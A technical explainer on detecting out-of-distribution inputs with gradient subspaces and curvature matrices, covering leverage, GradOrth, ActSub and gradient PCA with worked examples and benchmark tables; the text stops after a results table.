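# Detecting novel inputs with gradient subspaces and Fisher information

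## What a parameter gradient says about an input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because a neural network returns an output for any input. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs will also return some value for a picture of a pizza (Miani, 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*). An OOD detector runs alongside the model and gives each input a novelty score, and the operator picks the threshold at which to flag an input.

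Some detectors score an input's novelty using the gradient of a trained network's output with respect to its parameters. At a given input, this gradient measures how much the output would change if each parameter were changed slightly. The detectors compare the gradient at a new input with the gradients at familiar inputs and treat a mismatch as a sign of novelty. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, state that such a monitor should give low scores to inputs from the training distribution and high scores to inputs far from it, and should be fast enough to run alongside the predictions.

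The experiments repeatedly use two measures of success. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random ID one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than random guessing. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and a useless detector gets 95%. For example, if four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 3.5, 5 and 6, the OOD input scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. To accept at least 95% of the ID inputs, the detector has to accept all four, which means it also accepts the OOD input at 3.5, so FPR95 is 33%. The detector looks good on AUROC and mediocre on FPR95 because AUROC takes in every threshold, while FPR95 uses only one, near the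 scores of the most unusual ID inputs.

These detectors usually aim to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which Sharma and colleagues describe as the uncertainty due to lack of data. It differs from uncertainty due to noise, which more data cannot reduce. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, for example, or be sure of a digit so badly written that readers split between 3 and 8. But if a coin has been tossed only twice, its bias is unknown, and more tosses would reveal it. A classifier can output 50–50 in either situation, so its output probabilities do not distinguish noise from lack of data. Large networks can have a lot of epistemic uncertainty because many parameter settings fit the training set about equally well but can still give different predictions for an input unlike anything in it.

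### The output gradient and the loss gradient

Write θ for the network's P parameters and f(x, θ) for its C outputs, which in a classifier are one raw score per class. The output gradient, or Jacobian, is

J(x) = ∂f(x, θ) / ∂θ,

a table with C rows and P columns whose entries show how fast each output moves with each parameter. It depends on the input and the trained parameters and on nothing else. The loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss ℓ at one input, and by the chain rule it is the output gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs:

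g(x, y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∂ℓ(f, y) / ∂f.

For squared error with a factor of ½, the second term is the prediction minus the target. For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, it is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is a vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. Both are prediction errors, and computing them requires a label y.

A test input has no label, so computing a loss gradient requires choosing one, and the choice can reverse which of two inputs has the longer gradient. Suppose there are three classes, and the network predicts probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for one input and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another. If the detector uses the predicted class as the label, the prediction errors have lengths of about 0.024 and 0.73, so the second input's gradient is thirty times longer, other things being equal. If the detector instead assumes a uniform label, a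 third for each class, the lengths are 0.79 and 0.08, and the first input has the longer gradient. The loss gradient under the predicted label will also be tiny whenever the network is confidently wrong, however strange the input. Any loss-gradient score therefore partly measures the network's ordinary confidence. The output gradient avoids this but takes more computation and memory. A loss gradient needs only J(x)ᵀ times one vector, which takes one backward pass, while the full output gradient takes C passes. For a network with 25 million parameters and 1,000 classes, the output gradient for a single input has 25 billion entries, or 100 gigabytes at ordinary precision.

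### Hessian, Gauss–Newton and Fisher

To judge whether a gradient is familiar, a detector needs a summary of the gradients on the training data. The matrices that serve this purpose come from the study of curvature. The Hessian H is the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the loss curves along that direction. Moving the parameters in a sharp direction quickly damages the fit to the training data, while moving them in a flat direction hardly matters. For a sum of losses over N training examples, the Hessian splits in two:

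H = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ) + Σₙ Σₘ eₙₘ ∇²fₘ(xₙ).

Here Λₙ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, eₙₘ is the prediction error in output m, and ∇²fₘ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. The first sum is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN), written G below. Λ is the identity matrix for squared error and diag(p) − ppᵀ for softmax cross-entropy, neither of which depends on the label. The GGN also never has negative eigenvalues, though the Hessian can.

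The Fisher information matrix starts from the model's predicted distribution rather than the loss:

The Fisher information matrix is F = Σₙ E[ ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ) · ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ)ᵀ ], where y is drawn from the model's predictive distribution at xₙ.

For a small parameter change δ, the quantity ½ δᵀFδ approximates the total Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions before and after the change. Some papers sum F over the training set and others average it. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, a tutorial on these matrices, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn that software mixes the per-example loss with such scaling factors. The factor doesn't change the eigenvectors, but it scales the eigenvalues, so it matters to any method that adds a constant to them.

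The Fisher matrix equals the GGN for squared error and for softmax cross-entropy. More generally, the two are equal whenever the network's outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential-family distribution, because the second derivative of the log-likelihood then does not depend on y (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*). Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, gives two stricter conditions under which the GGN equals the Hessian: every prediction error is zero, or the network is linear in its parameters. In classification the errors can only approach zero, so for a real classifier the equality is approximate at best.

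A network with ReLU units, which output max(0, input), is piecewise linear in its inputs and in the parameters of any one layer, but not in the parameters of all layers together. For example, a · max(0, wx) has a mixed second derivative in a and w equal to x wherever the unit is active. Sharma and colleagues argue that the extra term vanishes because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, but these derivatives across layers remain, so only the small errors at the end of training justify dropping the term.

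The term "empirical Fisher" refers to two different matrices. In statistics it usually means F as defined above, which is "empirical" because the inputs are a sample, although the labels come from the model. In machine learning it more often means Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ, where gₙ is the loss gradient at the actual training label. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this second matrix is not even a sampling estimate of F, since the training labels do not come from the model, and that it does not in general capture curvature. The objection dates back at least to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014). In least squares, for example, the second matrix weights each training input by its squared error, so it is zero for a model that fits perfectly, even though the curvature of the loss is unchanged. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) cites Kunstner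 and colleagues for the claim that the empirical Fisher essentially coincides with the GGN, which is correct for the first matrix but not for the second.

### Why a few directions carry most of the curvature

One reason the GGN can be zero in many parameter directions is that the number of training examples limits its rank. Each example contributes a term J(xₙ)ᵀΛₙJ(xₙ) of rank at most C, the number of outputs, so the GGN of N examples has rank at most N × C. For a network with 300,000 parameters and 1,000 ten-class training examples, the GGN is exactly zero in at least 290,000 independent directions. With 60,000 examples the bound is 600,000, which exceeds the number of parameters, so it no longer guarantees any zero directions.

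It helps that the eigenvalues fall off fast. Miani and colleagues measured the decay with the Lanczos algorithm, which finds a matrix's largest eigenvalues from matrix-vector products, without storing the matrix. They describe the decay as exponential, and Miani's thesis reports the same for trained networks of 15,000, 40,000 and 300,000 parameters. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) fits a power law to the Hessian instead. The difference matters for a method that keeps only the top hundred directions. If eigenvalues halve every ten places, the hundredth is about a thousandth of the first. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, the hundredth is still a hundredth of the first, and the method discards much more. The two claims concern different matrices and different networks, so neither curve can be assumed to hold in general.

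There is firmer agreement about the coarse shape, a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far above it. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, calls the pattern persistent and explains it by a nearby, highly symmetric reference configuration, which comes into view when one modifies the architecture, the data distribution or the way distances between parameters are measured. There the symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal or zero. Returning to the original configuration breaks the symmetry of the Hessian, and the clusters and outliers appear. The same mechanism yields similar structure in the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) has numbers for a ten-class network. <br>

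The eight leading eigenvalues in *Hessian Surgery* (2026) range from 828.6 down to 20.5. The median bulk eigenvalue is 0.0134, so even the smallest of the eight is about 1,500 times the median. Theory predicts about one fewer outlier than there are classes. The ninth eigenvalue was near zero and the tenth was −1.1, which the paper attributes to noise from estimating the Hessian on small batches. Noise of that size is about eighty times the median bulk eigenvalue, so methods that rely on ranking the flat directions may be unreliable.

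Language models are harder to measure. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the Hessian eigenvalues of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters under a power-law envelope, but only after re-expressing each weight matrix through its singular values and setting all interactions between layers to zero. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) tested the effect of dropping cross-layer terms on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They multiplied random vectors by the Hessian with and without those terms, and the results had a relative difference of 94% and a cosine similarity of 0.31.

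Granziol and Juarev found isolated outlier eigenvalues in the full Hessian of Pythia language models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the outliers were clear only at a suitable numerical step size. When the step was too large or too small, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. For OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, they report very large negative eigenvalues, which the GGN cannot have. They used ten Lanczos iterations over short text sequences for that plot and call it only indicative. The evidence for a few dominant directions is good for small and medium classifiers but weaker for large language models.

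### Leverage: the same idea in linear regression

In linear regression the prediction is f(x) = θ · x, and the output gradient is the input x itself. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X. With squared error (again with the ½) and noise of variance 1, the Hessian, the GGN and the Fisher matrix are all XᵀX. The statistic

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

is the leverage of x. Multiplied by the variance of the noise, it is the variance of the fitted prediction at x, that is, how much the prediction would vary if one collected fresh noisy labels at the same training inputs and fitted again.

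Suppose there are three training inputs with two features each: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). Then XᵀX has rows (14, 11) and (11, 9), and the leverage of an input (a, b) is (9a² − 22ab + 14b²) / 5. The training inputs have leverages 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The input (3, 1) has leverage 5.8, even though both of its values occur in the training data and it is shorter than (3, 2), because its two features never appear in that combination. XᵀX has one sharp direction, roughly (0.78, 0.62), with eigenvalue 22.8, and one flat direction at right angles to it with eigenvalue 0.22. Only 12% of the squared length of (3, 1) lies along the flat direction, but leverage divides the squared length along each direction by its eigenvalue, so the flat direction contributes 93% of the leverage.

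Leverage also behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. Adding (3, 1) to the training set, with any label, cuts its leverage from 5.8 to 0.85. Repeating every training input ten times divides all leverages by ten but leaves the label noise unchanged.

The Fisher information matrix does not always have an inverse. Miani's thesis gives the example of a line with slope θ₁ and intercept θ₂ fitted to a single training point, x = 1/3 with y = 1. Every pair with θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 3 fits the point, so moving between these pairs leaves the training prediction unchanged but changes the prediction at every other x. Large networks have a great many of these free directions, in which the parameters can change without affecting the training predictions. Two common remedies are to add a constant α to every eigenvalue before inverting, and to drop the inverse and measure only the part of the gradient that lies in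 the free directions.

### A weighted squared length

For a neural network, the detectors put the gradient where linear regression has x, and a curvature matrix or a set of familiar gradients where it has XᵀX. With orthonormal directions vᵢ in parameter space and a weight mᵢ for each, the basic score is

score(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ ‖J(x) vᵢ‖²,

or Σᵢ mᵢ (g · vᵢ)² for a loss gradient. Miani and colleagues set two choices of weights side by side. One is 1/(λᵢ + α), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the GGN; it comes from the Laplace approximation, which treats the parameters as uncertain in proportion to how flat the loss is. The other is 1 where the eigenvalue is zero and 0 elsewhere, which gives a residual score, the size of the part of the gradient outside the familiar subspace. An in-subspace score does the reverse, with weight 1 on the sharp directions and 0 on the rest, and there a small value means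 novel. Some methods use the whole network's gradient and others only the last layer's.

The three-point example is small enough to compare the choices by hand, using the sharp direction as the familiar subspace. The input (6, 4) is twice the training input (3, 2).

| Input | Leverage (large = novel) | Residual score (large = novel) | In-subspace score (small = novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in training set | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
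| (3, 2), in training set | 1.0 | 0.10 | 12.9 |
| (6, 4), new | 4.0 | 0.38 | 51.6 |
| (3, 1), new | 5.8 | 1.19 | 8.8 |

The two new inputs have the highest leverage and the highest residual scores. The in-subspace score ranks the training input (1, 1) as the most novel of the four and (6, 4) as the least, because it depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction. A method that uses this score has to normalise the gradient or have a reason to expect that novel inputs produce short gradients.

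## Projecting last-layer gradients onto a subspace of familiar data: GradOrth

*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) detects out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers. It projects the gradient for the network's last layer onto a subspace built from a small sample of training images, and uses the length of the projection as the score, without normalising the gradient first. It sets the label in the loss so that an uncertain prediction produces a short gradient.

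### The procedure

The last layer of a classifier computes the class scores (logits) as f = Wh + b. The feature vector h contains the activations that the rest of the network passes to this layer, and W is a weight matrix with one row per class. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, h has 2,048 entries.

1. Run a small random sample of training images through the network and stack their feature vectors as the columns of a matrix R. Behpour and colleagues use 10 images per class on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 5 per class on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. That makes 10,000, 50 and 500 images.
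2. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 in feature space, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the sampled features extend along each one.
3. Keep the first k directions, where k is the smallest number for which σ₁² + … + σₖ² reaches 97% of the total. Store them as the columns of a matrix S.
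4. For a test image, compute the gradient G of the cross-entropy loss with respect to W, using a uniform label.
5. Project each row of G onto the subspace, which gives GSSᵀ, and take the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm). A low score marks the image as OOD.

Only the last two steps run at test time. The third step keeps 97% of the energy, which is the sum of squared singular values. The paper's appendix defines the ratio without the squares, in which case 0.97 would correspond to only 94% of the energy, but the results barely depend on this setting.

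*GradOrth* follows GradNorm, an earlier detector that scores an input by the plain norm of its gradient, in using a vector of ones as the label to stand for a uniform distribution over the classes. (An earlier version of the paper does not state the label.) The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is then Cp − 1, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and C is the number of classes. This is C times p − 1/C, the error against a uniform label, and the constant C doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. The usual formula, p − y, is wrong here because it holds only for labels that sum to one. With 1,000 classes, it would give p − 1, which has a length between 31.59 and 31.61 whatever the network predicts.

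### Why activations can stand in for gradients

GradOrth never computes a gradient on the training images. It uses their features instead, which works because of how a linear layer's gradient is built. By the chain rule,

G = e hᵀ,

where e is the error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Row c of G is the feature vector h multiplied by the single number e_c, so every row lies on the line through h. For a batch of images the gradient is Σₙ eₙhₙᵀ, and each of its rows is a weighted sum of the batch's feature vectors. Gradient descent can therefore move the rows of W only within the span of the features. Behpour and colleagues derive this for squared error and cross-entropy, and they extend it to convolutional layers by cutting the layer's input into patches and treating each patch as a feature vector.

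The argument is exact only for a layer whose inputs stay fixed during training. In a deep network the earlier layers change too, so the finished network's features only approximately span the space of W's updates.

The subspace also contains more than the training gradients, because it pairs every error vector with every familiar feature, including pairs that never occurred in training. GradOrth can therefore detect an unfamiliar feature but not an unfamiliar combination of a familiar feature with an error. For squared error, the last layer's GGN is block-diagonal, with one copy of RRᵀ for each of the C classes, and GradOrth's subspace is the span of that matrix's leading eigenvectors. For cross-entropy, the GGN also weights each training image by how uncertain its prediction is and links the classes, but GradOrth leaves out both the weighting and the links.

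### The score is a product of two lengths

Substituting G = e hᵀ into the projection gives e(SSᵀh)ᵀ, the product of a column and a row. The L2 norm of such a matrix is the product of the two lengths, so

score(x) = ‖e‖ · ‖Sᵀh‖, with ‖e‖ = √(Σ_c p_c² − 1/C)

if the constant factor C is left out. The first factor depends only on the predicted probabilities. It is 0 when they are all equal and close to 1 when the network puts nearly all its probability on one of many classes. The second factor is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies in the familiar subspace. Both come out of an ordinary forward pass, so computing the score takes no backward pass at all.

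If α is the angle between h and the subspace, the second factor equals ‖h‖ cos α. The plain L2 gradient norm is ‖e‖ · ‖h‖, so the projection just multiplies it by cos α. Suppose there are three classes, the features have three entries, and the familiar subspace is the plane spanned by the first two feature entries. The last input below has twice the feature vector of the input above it, and therefore twice the logits if the layer has no bias.

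| Input | Feature vector | Predicted probabilities | Plain gradient norm | GradOrth score (small = novel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | (3, 4, 0) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | (4, 3, 0) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar | (1.8, 2.4, 4) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.96 | 2.38 |
| Unfamiliar, doubled | (3.6, 4.8, 8) | 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 8.16 | 4.90 |

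The plain norm gives the clear familiar input and the first unfamiliar one the same score. The projection separates them, but GradOrth still ranks the ambiguous familiar input as by far the most novel of the four, because the network is unsure of its class. It also ranks the doubled unfamiliar input as the most familiar, because its feature vector is long.

On real features the extra factor, cos α, may also vary little. At a threshold of 97%, the subspace keeps 97% of the total squared length of the sampled training features, so their cos α is typically about 0.98. An unfamiliar feature with a fifth of its squared length outside the subspace has a cos α of 0.89, which lowers its score by about 9% relative to a familiar one. Halving the score requires about three quarters of the squared length to lie outside. Network confidence and feature length can easily vary by more than 9% between two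 images of the same class.

Behpour and colleagues illustrate the method with the angle α, but their score is the length of the projected gradient. Dividing it by the length of the full gradient would cancel ‖e‖ and leave cos α, which depends only on the features.

### Results in 2023

On ImageNet, Behpour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. Their OOD images were plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures from a fourth dataset, all from categories that do not occur in ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they tested a DenseNet-101 with six OOD datasets of house numbers, scenes and textures. They took most of the rival methods' ImageNet results from an earlier paper and re-ran the gradient-based rivals themselves. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the OOD datasets, with GradOrth's AUROC in the last column.

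| Training data and network | GradOrth | GradOrth without SVD | GradNorm | Best rival | GradOrth AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 18.88 | 32.69 | 40.29 | 22.73 (ASH-B) | 95.90 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 27.65 | 38.58 | not reported | 31.64 (DICE + ReAct) | 93.25 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 12.01 | 18.78 | 26.77 | 15.05 (ASH-S) | 96.99 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 33.35 | 41.41 | 45.98 | 41.40 (ASH-S) | 92.82 |

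The competing methods in the fifth column do not use gradients. ASH removes most of a layer's activations and adjusts the rest, DICE keeps only the most important weights, and ReAct caps unusually large activations. Two of GradOrth's averages differ from those in the paper's main tables, which give 18.57 for ResNet-50 and 12.34 for CIFAR-10, because neither of those figures is the mean of its row. The paper's appendix gives the correct ResNet-50 average, 18.88.

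GradOrth had the lowest average FPR95 in all four settings, but not the lowest on every dataset. ASH-B was slightly better on Places with ResNet-50 (33.45 against 33.67). On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, had an FPR95 of 23.07 on one version of the LSUN scenes, against 48.09 for GradOrth. The paper's largest gain, 8 points over ASH-S on CIFAR-100, comes mostly from Places365, where ASH-S accepted 85.86% of the OOD images and GradOrth accepted 48.61%. Over the other five datasets, the gap averages about 2 points.

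The method is much weaker when the novel images resemble the training images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images as the novel data, FPR95 was 41.7 and AUROC 94.1. With the roles reversed, FPR95 was 78.6 and AUROC 77.5. Behpour and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of 173 object classes from DomainNet, which shows the same objects in several styles. AUROC was 86.2 for sketches of the same classes and 79.3 for photographs of new classes. The detector is meant to catch new classes, because the network cannot label them correctly, but it missed 82% of these photographs at the usual threshold.

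The other ablations varied the layers, the sample size and the norm. Averaging the projected gradients over all layers instead of using only the last one raised FPR95 by 1.5 points on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-100, and by about 1 point on CIFAR-10. Behpour and colleagues conclude that the last layer is consistently better, though using all layers did slightly better on a few individual datasets. Going from 5 to 40 images per class lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 33.35 to 32.92. The L2 norm did best, and the norm that keeps only the largest entry did worst.

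The threshold results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100, keeping 80%, 90% or 97% of the energy made little difference, with average FPR95 of 33.49, 33.39 and 33.35. Yet the variant without SVD, which according to the paper projects onto the whole space of the sampled features, had 41.41. If that amounts to keeping 100% of the energy, discarding the last 3% brings nearly the whole gain, and discarding another 17% changes almost nothing. This is possible because the last 3% may be spread over hundreds of directions that hold a much larger share of the length of unfamiliar features than of familiar ones. But Behpour and colleagues tested no threshold between 97% and 100%, and they give no formula for the variant. On ImageNet, 10,000 features in 2,048 dimensions would normally span the whole space, which would make the variant the plain L2 gradient norm. If their code instead multiplied the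 gradient by the raw feature matrix, the variant would weight each direction by its singular value, and the ablation would compare two different scores.

### Re-runs since 2023

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) re-ran GradOrth in *GradPCA* to compare it with their own detector, which applies principal component analysis (PCA) to gradients averaged by class. Their CIFAR-100 network was a ResNet pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned. GradOrth had an average FPR95 of 31.79, close to its original result on a different network. It ranked fifth, behind a kernel PCA detector (23.12), GradPCA (27.87), DICE (28.30) and a PCA detector that uses reconstruction errors (30.14). Of these four, only GradPCA uses gradients. DICE works on the classifier's weights, and the other two work on activations.

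The results on ImageNet were much worse. With a network trained only on ImageNet, GradOrth had an FPR95 of 34.97 and an AUROC of 90.34, compared with 18.88 and 95.90 in the original paper's ResNet-50 test. With a network pretrained on more general data, its FPR95 was 95.88, no better than random guessing, and its AUROC was 66.08.

The two measures disagree in that last result because ImageNet images scored higher than OOD images on the whole, but the lowest-scoring 5% of them scored below nearly all the OOD images. One possible cause is that GradOrth multiplies a score based on the network's outputs by one based on its features. If the network is unsure about some ordinary images, as it may well be with 1,000 classes, their error vectors are short and their scores are low, so accepting them means lowering the threshold until almost everything passes. Seleznova and colleagues find a related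 pattern across detectors of these two kinds. Those that look for abnormal outputs, such as low confidence, often get worse on pretrained networks, while those that measure distance from the training features tend to improve.

### Detectors that use only the activations

GradOrth can be computed without gradients, since both factors come from the forward pass. The gradient only provides a reason to multiply the projected feature length by a measure of confidence. The same algebra underlies an older dispute about whether plain gradient-norm scores need gradients. Behpour and colleagues report no test of the projected feature length alone, or of cos α alone, so it remains unclear whether the confidence factor helps.

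Several later detectors start directly from the feature vector. ActSub, from *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025), takes the SVD of the weight matrix W instead of the training features. It divides feature space into directions that strongly affect the logits and directions that hardly do. In ResNet-50, W maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions do not affect the logits. One further direction adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. ActSub sets the dividing point so that the two parts of the training features have equal average length.

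ActSub then computes a separate score for each part. In the directions with little effect, it measures the angle between the test feature and its closest matches in a random 10% of the training set. In the directions with a strong effect, it modifies the activations and computes an energy score, which depends on the size of the logits. It then multiplies the two scores, using an exponent tuned on validation data. Zöngür and colleagues report that the directions with little effect work better for inputs far from the training data, and that restricting the modified activations to the other directions helps for inputs close to it. They explain that training pushes every input, including an OOD one, towards the known classes, but leaves the directions that the classifier ignores close to their random starting state.

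ActSub splits the feature space differently from GradOrth. GradOrth keeps the directions in which training features are large, whether or not the classifier uses them, while ActSub divides directions by their effect on the output. Features can vary a lot in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction, and GradOrth treats this variation as familiar, whereas ActSub uses it to look for novelty.

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the part of the feature vector that GradOrth discards. They run PCA on training features to find the main directions. For a test feature, they keep the part along those directions unchanged, randomly rotate and rescale the rest, and score the input by how far the feature moves. With a single step, the score is a randomly weighted length of the part outside the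 main directions, so it is a noisy residual score.

The evidence for this method is weak. On a dataset of skin disease images, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100 and an FPR95 of 0, and without the perturbation an AUROC of 99.77 and an FPR95 of 42.04. The last two figures cannot both come from a single set of scores. If 42% of OOD inputs fall below the threshold that 5% of ID inputs exceed, then at least 2.1% of all pairs of one ID and one OOD input are in the wrong order, and the AUROC can be at most 97.9. Their comparison also omits GradOrth and covers only three scores combined with ReAct.

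Projection can improve or worsen an activation-based score, depending on the score and the subspace. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared scores with and without projection on VGG-13, an older convolutional network. It measured the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which is lower for better detectors. Projecting onto a single global subspace improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons. The same projection worsened a score based on predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) in 38 of 40, although a subspace chosen by the predicted class improved that score in 40 of 48. A projection averaged over classes worsened the PCA reconstruction error score in all 40 comparisons. So GradOrth's gain from its SVD step on four networks does not show that projecting onto familiar directions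 is useful in general.

In the penultimate layer, the features of a well-trained classifier often concentrate in a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes, but adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to fool the network, can imitate those features. Seleznova and colleagues therefore argue for keeping gradients, which have far more dimensions, because an unfamiliar input is then less likely to land in the familiar subspace by chance or by an attacker's design. GradOrth lacks this protection, because an input that imitates familiar features closely enough has a last-layer gradient inside the subspace whatever its error vector is.

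## Principal components of whole gradients

GradOrth uses only the last layer's gradient. A gradient over all the layers may hold more information, but it has one entry per parameter. For a ResNet-18, a small image network with 11.17 million parameters, the gradient for one image takes 45 megabytes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, which are the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. For these gradients, that matrix would have 125 trillion entries and take 500 terabytes.

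### A smaller matrix with the same eigenvalues

PCA can do without the covariance matrix if there are fewer examples than parameters. Let F be the table whose N columns are the gradients of N training examples. Apart from centring and a constant factor, the covariance matrix is FFᵀ, with one row and column per parameter. The matrix FᵀF has only one row and column per example, and its entries are the inner products between pairs of gradients. Suppose v is an eigenvector of FᵀF with length 1 and eigenvalue σ. Then

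FFᵀ(Fv) = F(FᵀFv) = σ · Fv,

so Fv is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √σ, and dividing by that length gives the principal component.

When the columns of F are output gradients, FᵀF is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entries describe how training on one example affects the output on another. If a training step adds η times the output gradient at one input to the parameters, and η is small, the output at a second input changes by about η times the NTK entry for the two inputs.

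Even the smaller matrix can be too large to build. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* that the NTK of a ResNet-50 on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images has 1.69 trillion entries and takes at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to compute. Detectors therefore need to find the leading directions without building either matrix.

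### Reducing the gradient and reusing existing detectors

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, project the gradient onto a few hundred directions and hand the resulting short vector to detectors that normally work on a network's features or outputs. They avoid choosing a label by differentiating the energy, which is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Its gradient is

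∇E(x) = − Σ_c p_c ∇f_c(x),

the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities, with the sign reversed. They subtract the mean gradient of the training data and divide each entry by its standard deviation. For two of their CIFAR-10 networks, the scaling factors contained so many infinite values that they left out the division.

Power iteration finds the principal components without forming the covariance matrix. It starts with K random directions in parameter space and computes the inner product of every training gradient with each direction. For each direction, it then sums the training gradients, weighted by those inner products, which multiplies the direction by the covariance matrix. It makes the results perpendicular to each other and repeats the process, and the directions turn towards the K leading eigenvectors. Automatic differentiation can compute the inner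 products and weighted sums one batch at a time, so the gradients never have to be stored. The method is still slow, and finding 200 components for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 14 hours on four graphics cards.

The faster alternative is to average the gradients of each class and use the averages as the directions. This took about 20 seconds for the same network. Wu and colleagues compared how much each choice loses, using the distance to the nearest training examples (KNN) as the novelty score.

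| Subspace (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Squared length of test gradients outside it | Average FPR95 with KNN |
|---|---|---|
| 200 principal components | 0.7% | 21.55 |
| 10 principal components | 38% | 36.12 |
| 10 class averages | 46% | 39.14 |

The percentages are the squares of the paper's average reconstruction errors. Class averages are nearly as good as the same number of principal components, but ten directions are too few. For photographs of house numbers, which the network had not seen, about three quarters of the gradient's squared length lay outside the 200-dimensional subspace. That gap could be used by itself to detect novel inputs, but Wu and colleagues considered the part outside the subspace too computationally demanding, so their detectors use only the part inside it.

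They tried six detectors on the reduced vector. Two of them, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score, need logits, so they trained a single linear layer to predict the class from the reduced gradient. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this layer was 74.24% accurate, against 76.13% for the network itself, so the reduced gradient keeps most of the information about the class. ReAct and BATS use the same layer but first limit extreme values in some dimensions. The Mahalanobis detector and KNN measure distances between reduced gradients directly.

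The ImageNet tests used class averages and 50,000 training images. The table gives ResNet-50's average FPR95 over all four OOD datasets and its average without Places.

| Detector | Features, all four | Gradients, all four | Features, without Places | Gradients, without Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.76 | 32.38 | 62.49 | 43.17 |
| Energy | 57.47 | 27.90 | 54.83 | 37.20 |
| ReAct | 30.70 | 23.03 | 29.77 | 30.70 |
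| BATS | 57.55 | 23.42 | 54.94 | 31.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.51 | 87.30 | 76.13 | 83.06 |
| KNN | 56.30 | 43.43 | 49.65 | 46.88 |

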